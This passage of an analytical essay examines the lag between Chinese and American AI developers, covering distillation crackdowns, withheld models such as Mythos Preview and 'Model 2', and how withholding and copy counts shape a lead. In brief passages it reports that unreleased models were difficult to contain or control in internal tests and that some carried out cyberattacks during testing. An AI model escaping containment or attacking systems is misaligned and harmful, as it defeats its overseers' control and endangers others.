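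Chinese models are also weak in areas that safeguards don't block. scaling01 reported that K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 was 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles. A simpler explanation is that followers do worse on harder tasks, including hacking.

K3.1 Pro is further evidence against the idea that hacking ability was out of Moonshot's reach. Franzen compared it with K3 on Artificial Analysis's tests:

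| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (hacking) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (hacking) | 41% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

In three months the scores for hacking and command-line work rose sharply, while those for expert questions and physics barely moved. Reinforcement learning would produce this pattern, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Copying another model's agentic work would also produce it, if Moonshot had found a way around the safeguards. Neither institute has published an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro, which would allow a fairer comparison with July.

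scaling01 listed other possible explanations: the ease of following a known direction, tuning to popular benchmarks, and the bias from looking only at the fastest-growing Chinese companies. scaling01 thought distillation explained some of the progress, but that nobody knew how much.

### The crackdown

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, and the effects are better evidence of distillation's role than benchmark patterns are. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's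 work too.

These accounts are anonymous, and a company that is late has reason to blame others. Still, the accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation matters little.

Constantin reported that Moonshot responded by distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. One company's safeguards are therefore not enough to prevent distillation, because a follower can switch to the next-best model it can access. Meta's Muse Wonder scored below K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at particular tasks, and so worth distilling.

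The United States also restricted access to computing power at almost the same time. Since 19 November, data centres outside the country have needed a licence to give Chinese AI companies more than a set amount. Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad, is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It expects that losing its overseas access entirely would lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in about mid-2027.

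Both measures took effect within weeks of each other, so a wider Chinese lag in 2027 won't show which one worked. Z.ai may allow a partial comparison because it has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. If Z.ai falls behind as much as Moonshot does, the measure against distillation is the likelier cause.

Chinese developers may also adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it claimed matched models about three to four times its size. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the curbs to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

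### Where "nine months" comes from

On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible damage at "up to nine months". The origin of this figure is unclear. Reuters' sources described delays to particular models, saying that GLM-5.5 might slip from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Kimi K4 by about six months.

Several other calculations also give about nine months, but they measure different things. By the day of the headline, K3's own lag had reached 8.7 months, counted from early March, when the frontier first passed K3's ECI score. That lag had grown only because time had passed, and K3.1 Pro had already replaced K3. In July, scaling01 projected when two Chinese companies would match the ECI score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with central estimates of 8.6 months after that model's release for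 Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai. Those projections were made before the crackdown, so they can't be forecasts of its effect.

The nine months could be the whole lag or an addition to it. A total of nine months would be close to the 9.4 months Chinese models took to pass OpenAI's o3. Added to the recent average of about six and a half months, it would make a lag of more than 15 months, longer than any Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025.

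The effect of slower releases alone is easier to estimate. Because a follower's lag grows between releases, its average lag is the lag on release day plus half the interval. K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier when it came out. If each new model came as close as K3 did, Moonshot's average lag would be 7.4 months with six months between releases and 10.4 months with twelve. The lag for China as a whole would rise less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

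### How a scenario should model distillation

The present lag may be the wrong measure for a leader considering a pause. In a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If much of that capability comes from distillation, a leader that stops releasing better models also stops giving Chinese developers better answers to copy.

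A scenario can represent this by tying distillation to the leader's public models. In the earlier spillover equation, the follower closes a share σ of the gap to the leader's true level L each year. With distillation, it can close only the gap to the best model it can query, P. If the leader releases its models w years after finishing them, then

dF/dt = h·F + σ·(P − F), where P(t) = L(t − w).

F is the follower's level, h is the growth rate from its own research and g is the leader's growth rate. The follower's share of the leader's level settles at

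F/L = e^(−g·w) × σ/(σ + g − h).

Holding models back for w years therefore adds exactly w years to the lag. Stronger safeguards lower σ instead. This table uses the same invented rates as before automation in the earlier example (g = 1.2, h = 0.8 and σ = 0.6), and treats distillation as the only spillover:

| Case | Follower's share of the leader's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader releases immediately | 60% | 5.1 months |
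| Safeguards halve σ | 43% | 8.5 months |
| Leader waits six months to release | 33% | 11.1 months |
| Both | 24% | 14.5 months |

If safeguards stopped distillation completely, the lag would keep growing for as long as the follower's own research was slower.

Automating research makes the release date matter much more. If research became five times faster on both sides and σ stayed the same, the follower would settle at 23% of the leader's level with immediate release, but at about 1% with a six-month delay. A scenario that ties distillation to the leader's internal research would therefore keep the follower far too close. Theft doesn't depend on the release date, because a thief can take an unreleased model.

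The value of σ should also differ between abilities, and be close to zero for those the leader's safeguards block. The follower's own progress in those areas can still be fast. K3.1 Pro's hacking scores rose by 23 and 37 points in three months, so a scenario that assumes safeguards alone will keep hacking ability out of open-weight models needs another reason for the delay.

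## Claude Mythos (2026): models the leader has but does not release

A follower can distil only the models it can query, so a leader that withholds its best model from general release blocks one way of catching up. It also deprives outsiders of evidence they need to measure its lead. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a limited group, while it continued to sell weaker models to everyone else.

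### From internal use to public sale

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own account of the model's abilities and risks, dates the start of widespread internal use to 24 February. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model.

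In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers and exploited them without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. It let partners use the model to find and fix holes in their own software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to the public.

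In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi could name only one earlier model that its developer at first withheld completely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

The first public model of similar ability was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised it as the first generally available "Mythos-class" model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but when Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking task, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

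Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

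The release gap depends on which of these dates one uses:

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI publishes its results, 12 September 2024 | Release, 17 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| o3 | OpenAI announces it, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 3.8 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces it, 7 April 2026 | Fable 5 released, 9 June 2026 | 2.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5 released, 9 June 2026 | 3.4 |
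| Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5 restored, 1 July 2026 | 4.2 |

Measured from the announcement, the Mythos gap was shorter than OpenAI's gaps for o1 and o3. But the o1 and o3 figures are minimums, because OpenAI had both models before it described them. The start of internal use is known for Mythos Preview, so 3.4 months is the best single figure.

That figure doesn't apply to hacking. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, requests that trigger the cybersecurity classifiers still go to Opus 4.8. The public's access to AI for the most dangerous hacking tasks therefore hasn't improved since before Fable 5, though vetted security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2. In a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so for that work the public has nearly the best version.

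Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have been the first model with hacking abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's that anybody could run without its developer's safeguards. Z.ai published its weights in late August, about six months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview. If so, a follower gave the public this access before the leader did.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

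### Why public scores understate the lead

Public indexes often have no score for a withheld model. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased" without a score.

If a follower is four months behind by public scores and the leader held its model back for three months, the follower is really seven months behind. The follower may also have held its own model back, so

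true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the follower waited one month before its own release, the true lag is six months.

Measuring from a model's announcement instead of its release lengthens some of the lags on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, the first Chinese model to pass o3, came 9.4 months after o3's release but 13.2 months after its announcement. For o1, the lag rises from 7.2 months to 10.4. Both corrections assume that the versions OpenAI first described were as good as the ones it later released, and that the Chinese developers released their models immediately.

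Withheld models can also hide who is leading. OpenAI held first place on the index from 5 March to 9 June 2026, while Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic took first place as soon as it released Fable 5. OpenAI probably had unreleased models too, so the index doesn't show which company was really ahead that spring.

Anthropic does measure its withheld models. It built the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. But Anthropic cautions that AECI scores aren't comparable with public ones, so outsiders can't use them to place Mythos Preview on Epoch's chart. Mythos Preview's AECI score was also unusually uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks that were hard enough for the model.

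### How large the gap usually is

The reader of *AI 2027* who put the gap at about one month based that estimate on Anthropic's release dates. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so if Anthropic didn't yet have Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.5, the gap must have been shorter than 73 days. This inference was reasonable for those two models but soon became a poor guide, because Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 19 days after it released Opus 4.6.

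Other estimates are longer. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That puts the training two to five months before the model's first release in June 2024, or six to nine months before the October update, if he meant that version. Some of this time went on testing and further training, so staff may not have had a finished model throughout. One forum commenter assumed that internal models were usually about six months ahead, but wasn't confident in the figure.

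The choice matters as much as the choice of counting rule on Epoch's index, which gives an open-weight lag of four or six months. This table adds three possible release gaps to both figures, assuming that the followers release their models immediately:

| Release gap | True lag, if the public lag is 4 months | True lag, if the public lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (reader of *AI 2027*) | 5 months | 7 months |
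| 3.4 months (Mythos Preview) | 7.4 months | 9.4 months |
| 6 months (forum guess) | 10 months | 12 months |

Mythos Preview was an unusual model, so 3.4 months probably overstates the gap for an ordinary release. The low end of the table is a safer estimate for 2025 and early 2026, and the middle for the months since.

In August Anthropic disclosed another withheld model, called Model 2. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. It called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

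The size of that improvement depends on the test. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. thezvi guessed that Anthropic hadn't bothered to train an internal model on a wide range of general skills.

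The second test matters more for a scenario about automated research, but its scores are hard to convert into months. Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in its models' abilities, so even the leader can't say precisely how large its release gap is.

### Axios's account of November 2026

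On 24 November Axios reported that the gap between unreleased and public models had become much larger (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

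Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get products for business, science and mathematics built on those models, but not access to the models themselves.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the answers Mills quotes, neither company denied the gap.

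The account is hard to turn into a measurement because its sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is as vague as the adjectives in the scenarios that don't quantify the lead. The strongest public evidence is in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the companies had more capable models than they sold, at least for mathematics, but they don't show how many months ahead those models were.

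### How withholding changes a lead

A withheld model can widen the lead by speeding up its developer's research, but this effect was probably small in spring 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview didn't come close to doubling the pace of its AI progress. Of 18 staff members it surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic found that its models had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the faster improvement to causes other than AI doing research. In September it still described the speed-up from Fable 5.1 as in line with current trends.

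Suppose the withheld model makes its owner's research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, while public models make a rival's research 1.3 times as fast. Over a release gap of 3.4 months, the owner does 5.1 months of unassisted research and the rival does 4.4, so the owner gains less than a month. With the multipliers of 25 and 10 that *AI 2027* gives the leader and its Chinese rival in August 2027, the leader would gain 51 months over the same gap. The effect is therefore small enough to leave out of a scenario early on, but not once AI does most of the research.

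The leader also keeps some of its advantage after a public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect distillation attempts and frontier AI development work, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Fable 5 hands the development requests to an Opus model, so rivals can't use the full model for this work, while Anthropic's staff can.

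Withholding a model also protects the lead against distillation. Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then for 15 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, a total of 18 days. A large distillation campaign can collect millions of answers in that time, and a developer can use them in the last stages of training. But Moonshot had little time to do both, so Fable 5 is unlikely to explain much of K3's ability. Older Claude models, which were on sale throughout, could explain more.

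Withholding a model only partly protects a developer's lead. Thieves can still steal the weights, as Chinese spies do with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, and every partner with access gives attackers another possible way to reach the model. Rivals also learn what is possible when a developer announces a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview secret for six weeks, then announced that it could find and exploit security holes by itself.

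A withheld model can also do harm outside the company. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that an unreleased model carried out one of them.

Withholding a model also differs from pausing, because the leader's research continues. An analyst told Axios in August that if OpenAI and others slowed down and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between public and internal models makes it harder for society to understand and react to the technology. Wider access also keeps power less concentrated and lets more people use the models for safety research. These are good arguments against long delays for general abilities, but they are weaker for hacking, where a delay of a few months gives defenders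 time to repair their software.

### Copies and users

"Deployment gap" can also mean the difference in how widely two developers can deploy their models. Two companies with equally good models can run very different numbers of copies. The number of copies equals the computing power set aside for running models divided by the computing power each copy needs. If the leader has twice as many chips as the follower and its model needs half as much computing power, it can run four times as many copies.

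Scenarios about automated research depend on how many copies of a model the leader can run, because the copies do the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 top human programmers sped up 30-fold. RAND's model of economic advantage includes a separate gap for deployment.

Prices give a rough idea of what a copy costs in 2026. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, worth about $173. A budget of $1 million a day would pay for about 5,800 such agents, compared with 4,600 at the $50 price of Fable 5.1. Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. The same budget would buy about 1,200 fast agents, which together write half as much. (This ignores the cost of the text that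 agents read, and a developer pays less than list price to run its own models.)

Anthropic had limited capacity when it launched Fable 5. According to the Free Press Journal, subscribers' plans included the model only until 22 June, after which they might need to buy credits "until capacity expands". A leader short of chips may therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to withhold its best model.

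The number of users is a poor guide to how many copies of a model are running. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, so one customer can use as much computing power as many people asking occasional questions. User counts matter more for revenue and for how quickly an economy adopts AI. For research, the number of copies working on it inside each company is more useful. OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is one of the few published figures of this kind.

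The two senses of a deployment gap affect each other, because serving customers uses chips that could run research. For example, a leader with enough chips to run 100,000 copies of its model might use 60% of them for customers, while a follower with enough for 50,000 uses them all for research. The follower would then have 50,000 copies doing research and the leader 40,000. If the leader moved every chip to research, it would have 100,000, twice as many as the follower, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.
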